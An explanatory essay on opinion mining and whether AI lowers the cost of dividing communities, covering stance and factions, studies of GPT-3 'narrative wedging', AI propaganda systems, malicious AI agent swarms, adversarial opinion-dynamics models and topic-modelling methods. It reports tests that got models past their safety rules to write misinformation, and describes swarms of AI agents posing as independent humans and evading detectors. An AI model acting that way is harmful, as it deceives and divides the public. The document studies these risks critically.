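# Mining Online Opinion to Divide Communities: Methods, Misuse and Evidence

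## Opinion mining, factions and divisive framings explained

Opinion mining uses software to extract views and feelings from large amounts of text, such as product reviews, forum threads or public comments on a draft regulation. The field developed in the early 2000s, once the web provided large amounts of opinionated text, and much of the early work concerned shopping. Dave, Lawrence and Pennock (2003), in *Mining the peanut gallery*, imagined a tool that would use a product's reviews to list its attributes and summarize what people thought of each. Liu (2020), in the textbook *Sentiment Analysis*, traces the name "opinion mining" to that paper.

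The same methods can now sort a political discussion into groups, topics and positions to show which issues and wordings set the groups against each other. A moderator can use these results to make a forum calmer, but they might also be useful to an influence operation, which is an organized attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. It is hard to establish whether they really help such operations, partly because people discuss the question in imprecise terms.

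### The terms, in one local dispute

Suppose a town plans to replace the parking spaces on its main street with a cycle lane, and residents argue about it on a local forum. Opinion mining here would mean using software to analyse every thread and estimate how many residents back the plan and what they hope or fear from it.

Stance is the position a text takes on a named target: for, against or neither. A post that asks the council to keep the parking takes a stance against the lane. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, and it can differ from the stance. A resident who is delighted that the council may drop the plan writes a cheerful post against it. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, has a similar example of a writer excited to see Donald Trump leave the White House. A program that counts happy words would misclassify both writers'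 stances. The label "neither" means that nobody can extract a stance from the text, but the author may still hold one, as *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points out. For example, someone who only asks when the council votes may care a great deal about the result.

A faction is a group within a discussion whose members mostly side with one another on its disputes. Residents who defend the parking and also back each other on bus routes and bin collections form a faction, whatever their age or party. Nationality doesn't reliably identify a faction either. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) studied 305,217 comments on six crises between the two countries. They applied the label "India-aligned" only to forums, not to individual speakers.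 One reason was a popular comment on r/india during the fighting of May 2025, in which a user demanded to know why the Indian government had not evacuated villagers.

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others. One resident might call a cycle lane a safety measure while another calls it a cut in parking, and both descriptions are true. A divisive framing provokes opposite reactions from different factions or turns them against each other. If a resident presents the lane as a contest between newcomers and old families, the argument may no longer be about the street.

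A framing can be divisive without being rude. Khare and colleagues measured how contested a comment was by a flag that Reddit sets when a comment draws many votes in both directions. Comments focused on harm to civilians received the flag most often (10.4%), and economic ones least often (5.9%). Offensive wording hardly mattered, since toxic and non-toxic comments about civilian harm had rates of 10.2% and 10.5% respectively. The forum mattered most, with a rate of 11.7% in general-audience communities and 4.7% in India-aligned ones. The flag shows that votes split, but not who cast them. Still, the spread between forums suggests that whether a framing is divisive depends on its audience.

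Divisive content is also different from hateful content. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) sorted 5,457 hostile posts from seven state-backed campaigns and found that 50.1% attacked people for their identity, 30.4% attacked political opponents, and 19.5% attacked states and their foreign policy. The boundary is unclear even to specialists. On the hardest cases, pairs of experts reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

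### Measuring, writing and distributing

Using software to divide a community involves three tasks: measuring what divides it, writing messages that use those divisions, and getting the messages in front of people, which takes accounts, an audience and a way past the platform's defences. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, but discussions of such software often treat them as one.

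Goldstein and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They argue that a propagandist can succeed with a language model only if the model exists, the propagandist has access to it and a means of spreading its output, and the output affects its target. The last condition matters because a message can reach many people without affecting them.

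Measuring opinion, writing messages and distributing them are separate tasks, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Khare and colleagues used a commercial language model, GPT-5.2, to label the framing of several hundred thousand comments, and found which framings forums fought over. This is good evidence about measuring, but the comments came from ordinary participants during real crises, and nobody tested whether a message written to order with the same framing would also split a forum. Goldstein and colleagues cite research in which survey respondents rated machine-written articles as credible as real news. This is evidence about writing, but the researchers supplied the articles, so the result does not show whether an operator could have reached those respondents. When a platform removes a network of fake accounts, it has evidence that somebody was distributing messages.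 The operator may not have mined anyone's opinions first, since a newspaper is often enough to find out what a country is quarrelling about.

Liu writes in a textbook that opposing views on contentious issues "can be exploited to frame political issues" and to predict elections. That may well be right, but Liu offers it as an illustration of how the information could be used, so it is not evidence that anyone has done this successfully.

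### Ordinary uses of the measurement

Market research is the oldest use of opinion mining. Pang and Lee (2008), in *Opinion mining and sentiment analysis*, describe a computer maker that cannot understand why its laptop sells badly. Surveying people who did not buy the laptop is difficult, so the company gathers reviews and complaints from the web and uses software to summarize them. They also mention government agencies that want to analyze public comments on proposed rules, and programs that detect "flames", an old word for overheated messages.

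Flame detection is an early form of moderation, but judging by the Reddit results, a moderator who screens for offensive language will miss much of what a forum is fighting about. The measurement is also useful to social scientists. In the same study, Khare and colleagues followed 1,560 people who posted both inside and outside their usual group of communities, and found that they opposed the other side somewhat more often when posting outside that group (a score of 0.380 against 0.342). This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to cure division by sending people into each other's forums.

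Mediators need to know where factions agree as well as where they clash. Pang and Lee's list of what an opinion summary might contain includes points of disagreement, points of consensus and the communities that hold each opinion, which is close to what a mediator needs. In the cycle-lane dispute, such a summary might show that both factions want slower traffic. Political campaigns want much the same information for a different purpose, and, as Liu notes, campaign firms were paying for opinion research long before social media. A provocateur would want it too. The analysis looks the same in every case, so it reveals little about the intentions of whoever runs it.

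### Disagreement, dislike and persuasion

*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) gives the usual division of polarization into two kinds. Ideological polarization is a difference in policy preferences, especially when opinions cluster at opposite ends, and affective polarization is negative feeling or hostility between political groups. According to *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026), surveys measure ideological polarization with questions about policy. They measure affective polarization with "feeling thermometers", on which people rate their warmth toward a group, or with questions about their willingness to mix with the other side.

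Researchers disagree about how closely extreme positions and hostility are linked. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the two among users in several collections of chatbot conversations and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.23. This result may not extend to conversations between people, who may behave differently when an opponent is listening. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that the two can move in opposite directions, and proposes that this happens because text written with a chatbot's help stays cooperative in tone whichever side it argues. In the formal model of *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), however, dislike always rises when opinions spread apart around the border between two camps, though it can also rise without such a spread.

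The distinction between affective and ideological polarization matters for judging harm. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reviews survey evidence from 53 countries in which high affective polarization is correlated with democratic backsliding, but ideological polarization is not. Backsliding could itself breed dislike, so the correlation doesn't establish that affective polarization causes it. Still, the evidence is consistent with the idea that a society can tolerate a lot of disagreement. Ideological polarization can also rise without a hostile campaign, as it did in New Zealand, where the measured level doubled after the country moved to proportional representation in 1993.

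Persuasion and division can likewise occur separately. Good accident figures from a neighbouring town might persuade drivers and cyclists alike to support the lane without dividing them. A week of mockery might change no resident's view of the lane but make half of them unwilling to serve on a committee with the other half. An experiment that measured only changes in readers' policy views would record the mockery as having no effect. Persuasion is also not always the operator's aim. Goldstein and colleagues also list activating people who already hold a belief and distracting an audience from something else.

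### Three hard cases

A candidate who discovers that the rival party is split over immigration might talk about little else, in speeches and in advertisements that carry the candidate's name. This deceives no one about who is speaking, and any voter can guess the motive, so any manipulation lies in the framing. The political scientist William Riker used the word "heresthetic" for "structuring the world so you can win". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses it as a form of manipulation that works on the situation more than on anyone's beliefs. Riker's own examples were devices like gerrymandering, but choosing an issue that will divide a rival party seems closely related.

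The candidate's choice of framing needs defending, and it is not enough to reply that every campaign has to emphasize something. The encyclopedia rejects this kind of defence with an analogy: bumping into people is unavoidable on a crowded train, but that does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival out of the door. If the candidate privately thinks the arguments are bad, several of the philosophers surveyed in the encyclopedia would call the campaign manipulative. The campaign may also do damage, since making divisive issues more salient raises affective polarization in the voter-polarization model. It is not covert, though, because voters know whose message it is and the rival party can answer it.

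An activist might post a sincere plea about civilian deaths and infuriate half a forum. The framing is divisive by the definition above, but the activist neither deceived anyone nor wanted to divide the forum, and it would be strange to say they did something wrong. "Divisive" in this sense describes a reaction and is not in itself a criticism. A complaint against the activist would need something more, such as contempt for the people on the other side. Civilian harm was the most contested framing in the Reddit data, so a rule against whatever splits a forum would first affect people drawing attention to civilian deaths. The example is also a problem for anyone who hopes to catch operators by measurement alone, because an operator could copy the activist's post word for word and the software would give both posts the same score.

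The third case is a foreign account that posts an accurate news story while posing as a local. The story is true and its framing may be harmless, so any wrong must lie in the deception, the intent or both. Platforms have chosen to act against the deception. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), writing as Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said that most of what covert campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable from authentic speakers. Facebook therefore acts against the concealment rather than the content.

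British law also considers intent. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, misrepresenting one's identity or purpose can count as foreign interference even if all the information is true. But the misrepresentation must be material, there must be a link to a foreign power, and the person must intend an effect such as interfering with how people take part in an election, or be reckless about it. A foreigner who poses as a local for private amusement would not meet this test. Without a foreign link, even lying in elections is legal, with narrow exceptions, as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024) notes.

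There is less agreement about why the disguise would be wrong when the story is true. Ohlin (2021), in *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference*, sees nothing inherently wrong in foreign states voicing a view on an election, but thinks it is wrong to do so systematically and covertly, because a people has a collective right to decide its own future. *Influence War and Ethics* (2024) rejects that account of the harm, along with accounts based on war and sovereignty. Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, argue that the moral problem with troll factories such as Russia's Internet Research Agency does not reduce to effects on individuals. That seems right for the accurate news story, since each reader has learned something true and may not have been harmed.

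The best way to distinguish covert influence from open campaigning is therefore to ask whether the people behind a message are concealed, and it matters little whether they are foreign or domestic. Goldstein and colleagues note that in 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas that were spreading polarizing content about Brazilian politics, and that investigators linked them to Brazilian lawmakers and the country's president. The candidate with the immigration speeches would also be engaging in covert influence by having staff post those arguments unchanged under the names of invented local residents.

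## The argument that AI makes it cheaper to divide communities

Inventing local residents and writing their posts used to take paid staff, as did finding out what the real residents quarrel about. The argument that AI makes it cheaper to divide communities holds that software can now do much of this work. People who make the argument seldom spell it out, but it appears to need five premises:

1. Software can measure what divides a community.
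2. The measurement reveals more than an experienced operator would have guessed.
3. AI turns the measurement into suitable messages at low cost.
4. The messages reach the faction they are meant for.
5. The messages change that faction's attitudes or behaviour.

The conclusion depends on the five premises in different ways. If an experienced operator could have guessed everything that opinion mining shows, AI might still lower the cost of dividing a community, but the saving would come only from writing the messages. If the messages reach nobody or don't affect their readers, the operator has produced a lot of cheap text without dividing the community any further.

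### From a short story to a test of GPT-3

The best-known version of the idea is Scott Alexander's "Sort by Controversial", a short story from October 2018 in which programmers train a neural network to write controversial posts, using Reddit's option to sort posts by how controversial they are. When they try it on themselves, Boing Boing recounts, the network produces a statement about how to build the company's own software that some of them find obviously wrong and others obviously right. Each side thinks the other must have misunderstood, and people who had worked together peacefully start to fight. The program is called "Shiri's Scissor", after the programmer who built it, and LessWrong's *Scissors Statements* now defines a scissors statement as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement.

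The story assumes all five premises. Delivery is trivial because the victims share an office and a colleague shows them the statement. The story also takes the second premise to an extreme, since the machine finds a quarrel that the people involved didn't know they had.

In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined a more modest version of this argument. For CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, researchers tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled the year before, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. One was "narrative wedging", which means writing to members of particular groups, often defined by race or religion, to prompt some action or amplify divisions. A person wrote the instructions and edited GPT-3's output, and the researchers concluded that such a "human-machine team" could write credible targeted messages within minutes.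 They also found that GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language for this task.

This supported the third premise but provided little evidence for the others. Listing races and religions doesn't require opinion mining. The researchers themselves judged the wedging messages, and the survey often mentioned in press coverage tested a separate task, persuasion. In that survey, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The result is striking, but changing one's mind about sanctions is different from becoming hostile to one's neighbours. The researchers were also fairly cautious about automation. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), they thought no autonomous system of the time could replace the whole of Russia's Internet Research Agency.

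Most of the practical limits of 2021 have since gone. CSET needed special access to GPT-3, and Vice called the cost of running such a model prohibitive. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) describes a campaign system that could run on a single laptop with a freely downloadable model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that small organizations and even individuals could run such operations. It also found that models play political extremists more consistently than moderates, perhaps because a clear ideology makes the instructions clearer, so the most polarized voices may be the easiest to automate.

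Safety training has become another obstacle, but its strength varies by model. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report for NATO's centre on strategic communications, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tried to get eight models to produce misinformation against their developers' rules. The attempts succeeded 5.75% of the time with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 80% of the time with an open model whose safety training someone had removed. These models are no longer the latest, but the 80% figure matters more because an operator will pick the most compliant model. The test did not measure whether the resulting text would work.

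The same report makes the strongest version of the full argument, which is that AI agents can use sentiment analysis to find psychologically vulnerable communities, write for them and improve through feedback, with little human oversight. As evidence, it describes a seven-day health campaign that it says measurably changed behaviour. It does not make clear whether the campaign ran on real people or in a simulation, and it mentions no comparison group, so the example gives little reason to accept the argument's premises about reach and effect.

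### Whether the measurement tells operators anything new

Shiri's network has a real counterpart, but it only predicts controversy and doesn't write anything. In *Something's Brewing!*, Hessel and Lee (2019) trained software to predict which posts would split the votes in six Reddit communities. They found that what divides people is often specific to a community. "Crossfit", a kind of workout, was among the most controversial subjects in a fitness forum. The phrase "my parents" was associated with controversy in a personal finance forum, but with agreement in a relationships forum.

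Hessel and Lee's study also contains a good objection to the first premise. They doubt that even moderators can tell in advance which posts will cause trouble, since reactions depend partly on current events and who happens to be online. Early comments can also sway later ones, whatever the post says. So they included early comments in the data their software used. In one community, comments from the first 15 minutes, about four per thread, significantly improved its predictions. Features based on the shape and pace of the discussion carried over best from one community to another, while those based on the words of comments carried over less well. Early comments can help a moderator, who can wait 15 minutes, but an operator choosing what to post doesn't have any yet.

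The splits were also much milder than in the story. The posts that Hessel and Lee labelled controversial still averaged between 66% and 72% upvotes, depending on the community, compared with 90% or more for the uncontroversial ones. Hessel and Lee left out the posts in between, which makes the two kinds easier to tell apart than they would be on a live forum.

Even an accurate measurement might be useless to an operator who can do as well without it. Some computer scientists have studied this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical account of how opinions spread. Each person in it has a fixed private opinion between 0 and 1 and an expressed opinion that drifts toward those of their contacts:

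expressed opinion = (private opinion + weighted sum of contacts' expressed opinions) ÷ (1 + sum of the weights)

The weights represent how strongly people interact. If two neighbours with private opinions of 0 and 1 interact with a weight of 1, they settle at expressed opinions of 1/3 and 2/3. Researchers can then measure disagreement by adding up the squared gaps in expressed opinion between people who interact, and polarization by how far everyone's expressed opinions spread around the average.

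Researchers began to model an adversary who wants discord and doesn't care which side wins. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos did so in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (2020). Chen and Rácz independently studied an adversary who can change the opinions of a limited number of people (*Network disruption*, 2020). They found that even simple ways of choosing those people greatly increased discord.

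Both lines of work assumed that the adversary knew everyone's opinions. Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023) considered this unrealistic and, in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, studied an adversary who knows only who is connected to whom. This adversary picks the people whose conversion would cause the most discord and moves their private opinions to 1. On data from real networks, this caused about as much disagreement as methods that also used everyone's opinions. If that holds outside the model, a list of who follows whom might be as useful to an adversary as mining everyone's opinions.

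This conclusion may not hold, however. The mathematical guarantee applies when people start out close to agreement, so it is of little use for a town already at odds over a cycle lane. The adversary in the model also chooses only people, while much of the supposed value of opinion mining lies in finding wording that will set factions against each other. Tu and colleagues weaken the case for measuring opinions, but their model assumes that the adversary can convert anyone it picks, which is probably the hardest premise to defend.

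Drawing on recent persuasion experiments, Olejnik argues that AI persuades by producing masses of factual-sounding claims, and that tailoring them to the individual adds little. An operator could then skip the audience research and send everyone the same dense arguments. This objection is serious for campaigns meant to win votes but weaker for those meant to divide, because the experiments measured support for candidates and policies, not hostility between factions. A message that persuades both sides of the same thing brings them closer together. Olejnik's own example of a campaign also includes some audience research, since the system detects during the conversation that a voter cares more about schools than transit and reframes its case for housing to match.

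Operators might also post many versions of a message and keep those that get a reaction. An example in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), a study of news articles rewritten by language models, suggests that this could divide people without anyone identifying a faction. The version from a model tuned only for engagement was the most polarizing and directly criticized Donald Trump, while a model tuned to balance engagement and polarization wrote a milder one. This is a single article, but it fits the common worry that seeking attention creates conflict as a by-product. Operators might not even need a live audience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-3 simulates human sub-populations* reports that researchers who used GPT-3 to imitate social groups warned that others could use such imitations to find out which groups are easiest to manipulate.

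The second premise seems most plausible for an operator who doesn't know the community. A regular at the fitness forum has little need for software to learn that crossfit starts arguments, but a foreign contractor might need it. Whether contractors find the research worth paying for is a factual question, and documents leaked from companies such as China's GoLaxy are better evidence on it than any model.

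### Cheap messages and scarce attention

Few people now dispute that AI can write political messages cheaply. The better objection to the third premise is that writing may never have been the main expense. If writing takes up a tenth of an operation's budget, free AI writing saves only that tenth, and the operator still has to pay for accounts, an audience and replacements for whatever the platform removes. CSET drew a similar conclusion about defence, advising platforms to focus on fake accounts and other infrastructure because machine-written text is so hard to distinguish from human writing.

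Suitable text is also harder to produce than cheap text. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* found that language models can drive political positions apart while softening hostility, which a provocateur would not want. Operators can probably get around this with careful instructions or a model with fewer restrictions, but then somebody has to check the results, as CSET's editors did.

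Many sceptics think attention limits influence campaigns more than the supply of messages does. People already have more posts than they have time to read. If every operator doubles its output and nobody reads more, the average message gets half the attention it got before. The Internet Research Agency had plenty of messages in its 2016 Twitter campaign, but 1% of users saw 70% of the content, according to research cited in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025).

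CSET's researchers, quoted by Vice, suggested in reply that sending out many narratives may raise the odds "that one of them will go viral". Sending more messages helps if each one keeps the same chance of spreading, but most of the gain disappears when rivals also send more and all compete for a fixed amount of attention. An operator would therefore gain more as the only user of the technology than as one of fifty. The reply may also hold up better for a small forum, where a few dozen posts are enough to dominate a week's conversation and regulars read nearly everything.

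The same research found no detectable effect of the Russian campaign on opinions or turnout, which is the most direct objection to the fifth premise. Schroeder and colleagues answer that the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the agency succeeded in spreading either.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections, and that in 2024 the effects many had predicted did not appear and traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Their argument deserves considerable weight because several of the predictions were specific and 2024 was a fair test of them. It applies less well to communities smaller than an electorate, since a town could become much more bitter without any seat changing hands. The models of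 2024 were also weaker than today's, although improving the writing does not by itself get people to read it.

### Swarms as a way around the bottleneck

The argument of Schroeder and colleagues, 22 researchers from several disciplines, can be read as a reply to the sceptics. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms. Such a swarm would join a community and stay in it, whereas the operators of older botnets had them repeat a message in the hope that a platform's algorithm would pick it up.

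In their view, five advances make this possible. Agents can coordinate without a central command, map a social network to find receptive communities, and pass for human well enough to evade detectors that look for copied text. They can also test variants of a message quickly and run around the clock for months. Because such a swarm would already be part of the conversation, it wouldn't need to win a stranger's attention with each post.

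Division is one of several harms the paper describes, but it gives more space to false consensus, in which many seemingly independent voices agree and real people follow what looks like majority opinion. Across a whole society, this would make people appear more united than they are. The paper comes closest to the argument about division when it discusses "segmented realities", in which agents tell each community a different misleading story, in its own idiom, so that the groups find it harder to agree on anything. A swarm of agents could combine the two by building a false consensus inside each faction.

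Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting by accounts of unknown origin and value engagement above authenticity. The effects may weaken if platforms stop doing so, and platforms have some reason to act, because they earn nothing from users who give up on a feed full of bots. But Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to aim for a tolerable level of manipulation, not to eliminate it. The argument also depends on readers taking the agents for independent people. Readers would be less likely to do so as they grew more suspicious, but real users would also accuse one another of being bots, which could itself divide a forum.

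The most important assumption is that earlier campaigns achieved so little because of the limits of using people to run them. The paper uses the Internet Research Agency to illustrate these limits, which are cost, pace and experimentation, and AI could lift all of them. But if the agency failed because its audience was small and hard to move, a swarm would get the same result faster and for less money. The paper's evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and much of the disagreement between the paper and the sceptics seems to be about this question.

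### What a government gains from a divided public

Cheap persuasion matters only if somebody wants to use it to divide people. Hostile states and internet trolls are the obvious candidates, but a governing elite could also have a motive. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that repeatedly chooses between two policies, needs majority support for its choice, and can pay to shift public opinion. The cost rises ever more steeply with the size of the shift. The elite's preferred policy may change between periods as circumstances change.

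Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, and shifting a share x of the public costs 10x². If 80% of people oppose its policy, the elite has to win over 30% of the public to reach an even split, which in the model is enough for it to choose the policy. That costs 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, so the elite goes ahead. If 90% are opposed, it has to win over 40%, which costs 1.6, so it doesn't try. If the cost of persuasion halves, the second case costs only 0.8 and the elite goes ahead there too. Whenever it does go ahead, it stops at an even split, because further support would cost money and gain it nothing.

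An elite has another reason to keep opinion near an even split, which is that it may want the opposite policy next year. It can switch with little persuasion when opinion stands at 50%, but would have to undo its own work if it had built a majority of 80%. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split. The elite may even benefit from eroding a majority that currently agrees with it. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the move toward an even split.

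When two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, an evenly divided public is dangerous to the one in power because the rival can win it over just as cheaply. The elite in power may instead prefer a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than it is worth. With the numbers above, that takes about 82% support in the two-period version of the model. If persuasion costs half as much, it takes about 95%, and once the cost falls below 4x², even unanimous support can be overturned. Cheaper persuasion can therefore push elites toward consensus at first, then back toward an even split once no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, high costs can preserve a cohesive public, while low costs lead to maximal polarization.

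The model assumes that persuasion works if the elite spends enough, which is the premise sceptics doubt most. If persuasion is very expensive, the elite mostly leaves opinion unchanged. The incentive to divide also depends on uncertainty about the future, because a single elite that knew it would always want the same policy would have no reason to keep the public evenly divided once it had a majority. The mechanism applies only to whoever governs. A foreign operator has no policy to pass in the target country and gains nothing from being able to change policy there cheaply, so it must have other reasons for dividing people.

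Kunievsky defines polarization more narrowly than people usually do, as how evenly opinion splits, and acknowledges that this leaves out how people feel about each other. Under this definition, a town split 50–50 over a cycle lane is maximally polarized even if its residents stay on good terms. A town where 90% of residents despise the other 10% counts as fairly cohesive.

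## How text analysis measures what a community disagrees about

Analysts identify the sides in a town separately from what they disagree about, because a single score for how divided the town is shows neither. They find factions in records of who endorses or opposes whom, and topics in the texts people write. They then work out which position each text takes and which words one group uses more than another.

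Suppose a town council is building a new library and wants to close the old branch, and residents are arguing about it on an online forum. Some threads are about the project's cost, some about the closure and some about parking. A newcomer with ten thousand posts to read would not know which of these subjects divides the town, or how many camps there are, if any.

### Who sides with whom

Where people choose to spend their time is one sign of a faction. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) placed 10,006 Reddit communities on a political scale using records of who commented where, without analyzing what people wrote. The records covered 5.1 billion comments by 34.7 million people between 2005 and 2018.

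From this record, software gave each community a position in a space of 150 dimensions, putting two communities close together if surprisingly many of the same people commented in both. Waller and Anderson then picked a pair of communities that differ in politics but are otherwise alike, r/democrats and r/Conservative. The step from one to the other gives a direction in the space. To make this direction more reliable, they averaged it with the directions from nine similar pairs, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters. The output is a partisan score for every community:

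partisan score = average similarity to the right-wing communities in the pairs − average similarity to the left-wing ones

A cooking forum with a similarity of 0.5 to the right and 0.2 to the left would score +0.3, because its members overlap more with the right, even if they never discuss politics there. The subreddit r/LesbianGamers leans clearly left on this scale but is not very political. Waller and Anderson therefore calculated a second score, for how political a community is, by adding the two similarities instead of subtracting them.

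The partisan scores closely matched communities' stated political affiliations (a correlation of 0.92). For communities about cities, the correlation with the 2016 presidential vote was only 0.39. A town forum is more like a city community than a party one, so its score would be a rough guide at best. Waller and Anderson also warn that the scores describe a community's associations, not its individual members. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023), a study of how Reddit users discuss universal basic income, later extended the method to comments up to June 2022.

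Membership is informative on Reddit because people mostly choose communities they like. It is much less useful inside a single forum, where opponents meet in the same threads. An analyst there needs to know whether people react to each other positively or negatively.

In *Unpacking Polarization*, Fraxanet, Pellert and colleagues (2023) found factions in ratings from two sources. One was the discussion forum of the Austrian newspaper *DerStandard*, which shows who rated each comment up or down. The other was Birdwatch, the pilot version of Twitter's Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The researchers combined all the ratings between two people into one tie. They kept a tie only if the evidence was strong that more than 60% of the ratings would be positive (a positive tie) or that fewer than 40% would be (a negative tie). They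 then used software to search for the grouping with the fewest exceptions, meaning negative ties inside a group or positive ties between groups.

Four residents are enough to show the calculation. Ada and Ben upvote each other's posts, as do Cem and Dee. Ada and Cem downvote each other, as do Ada and Dee, and Ben and Cem, but Ben and Dee get on well. If the software puts Ada and Ben in one group and Cem and Dee in the other, the only exception is the friendly tie between Ben and Dee. Every other split leaves at least two exceptions.

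Thousands of people can be split into groups in too many ways to check them all. Fraxanet and colleagues tracked about 14,800 *DerStandard* users who had exchanged some 76 million ratings over eight years, so they ran an approximate search 200 times and kept the best result. They also allowed more than two groups, but two fitted best on both *DerStandard* and Birdwatch. The search only lists who belongs to which group, so someone must then work out what the groups are. On Birdwatch, the larger group tended to flag tweets by Republican-leaning authors as misleading, so the researchers inferred that it leaned Democratic.

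Once the groups are fixed, two further numbers describe how people behave in discussions of a given subject:

antagonism = negative ratings ÷ all ratings

alignment = 1 − (exceptions ÷ average number of exceptions after shuffling the positive and negative signs at random)

Antagonism measures how much people object to one another. Three of the six ties among the four residents are negative, so antagonism is 0.5 if each tie counts as one rating. Alignment measures how closely those objections follow the usual groups. Random shuffling would leave three exceptions on average, so alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

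The two measures had almost no correlation across topics in *DerStandard*. National elections scored high on both, and Fraxanet and colleagues call such topics wedge issues. Refugees and Covid-19 policy provoked a lot of antagonism but cut across the usual groups, since opponents of Covid measures in Austria came from both left and right. Corruption allegations followed the usual groups but caused little conflict, perhaps because few readers of a left-liberal newspaper wanted to defend the accused parties. Films scored low on both measures.

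Alignment and antagonism can also move in opposite directions over time. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, measured both on Community Notes before and after a change in how it selects notes. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while antagonism rose from 0.320 to 0.390. An analyst who looked only at the share of negative ratings would have concluded that the community was becoming more divided. Negative ratings also may not express hostility. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors may rate notes "not helpful" because it is an easy way to earn the right to write their own.

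The method depends heavily on data that most platforms don't publish. If a forum shows only likes, an analyst cannot tell whether two people who never like each other's posts disagree or just don't know each other. Fraxanet and colleagues note that relying on likes alone exaggerates how fragmented a community is. If a forum shows only replies, a person or a program has to read each one to decide whether it agrees or disagrees.

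If most of the library forum's votes come from threads about closing the old branch, the "factions" will be the two sides of that dispute, so we should expect them to disagree about it. This risk is smaller in *DerStandard*, where the groups come from eight years of ratings on many subjects.

### What people are arguing about

A topic model groups texts by subject without anyone listing the subjects in advance. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. It uses counts of how often each word appears in each text and ignores word order. The model treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and each text as a mixture of topics, and it adjusts both until they fit the counts. In the library forum, one topic might consist of "budget", "loan" and "contractor" and another of "spaces", "permit" and "bus". A post complaining that the car park will cost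 too much might be 60% the first topic and 40% the second. The model doesn't name the topics, so the analyst has to guess from the words what each one is about.

Newer models compare meanings instead of counting words. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) describes the usual steps in BERTopic, a widely used tool from 2022. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then groups texts with similar embeddings and describes each group by the words that are common in it and uncommon in the others. Each text goes into only one group, so the post about the expensive car park would count as being about cost or parking, but not both.

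*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) ran both LDA, an older model based on word counts, and BERTopic on Reddit discussions of AI in education. BERTopic separated out a set of posts in which "LLM" meant a law degree rather than a large language model, which a word-count model could not do. But LDA found several themes that BERTopic missed, including anxiety about losing jobs to AI. The researchers chose LDA as their main method and treated agreement between the two models as a sign that a theme was real.

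A language model can also propose the topics itself and describe them in ordinary sentences, as in *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), so the analyst doesn't have to interpret lists of words. TopicGPT's topics also matched human categories of Wikipedia articles better than those of the best older method (0.74 against 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match).

None of these approaches is clearly best. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites research in which people preferred the output of language models, although it was less stable and sometimes included invented content. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of QAnon's effects on personal relationships, ran three methods several times on the same 12,747 posts. BERTopic gave the most consistent groupings, followed by a language model and then LDA.

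Many current studies combine these tools. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied Reddit arguments about data centres, the large computing facilities that many American towns are now trying to keep out. They collected 798 posts with 102,328 comments and used a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, to classify each post as for or against data centres and explain the classification in a sentence or two. They then used BERTopic to group the explanations by topic and DeepSeek to summarize each group.

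The posts against data centres fell into four groups. The largest (43%) was about data centres' use of water and electricity, and the next (34%) was about secrecy and disputed approvals. Smaller groups covered political campaigns for a pause in construction (13%) and who would bear the costs (8%). The analysis produced four groups in all ten repeated runs.

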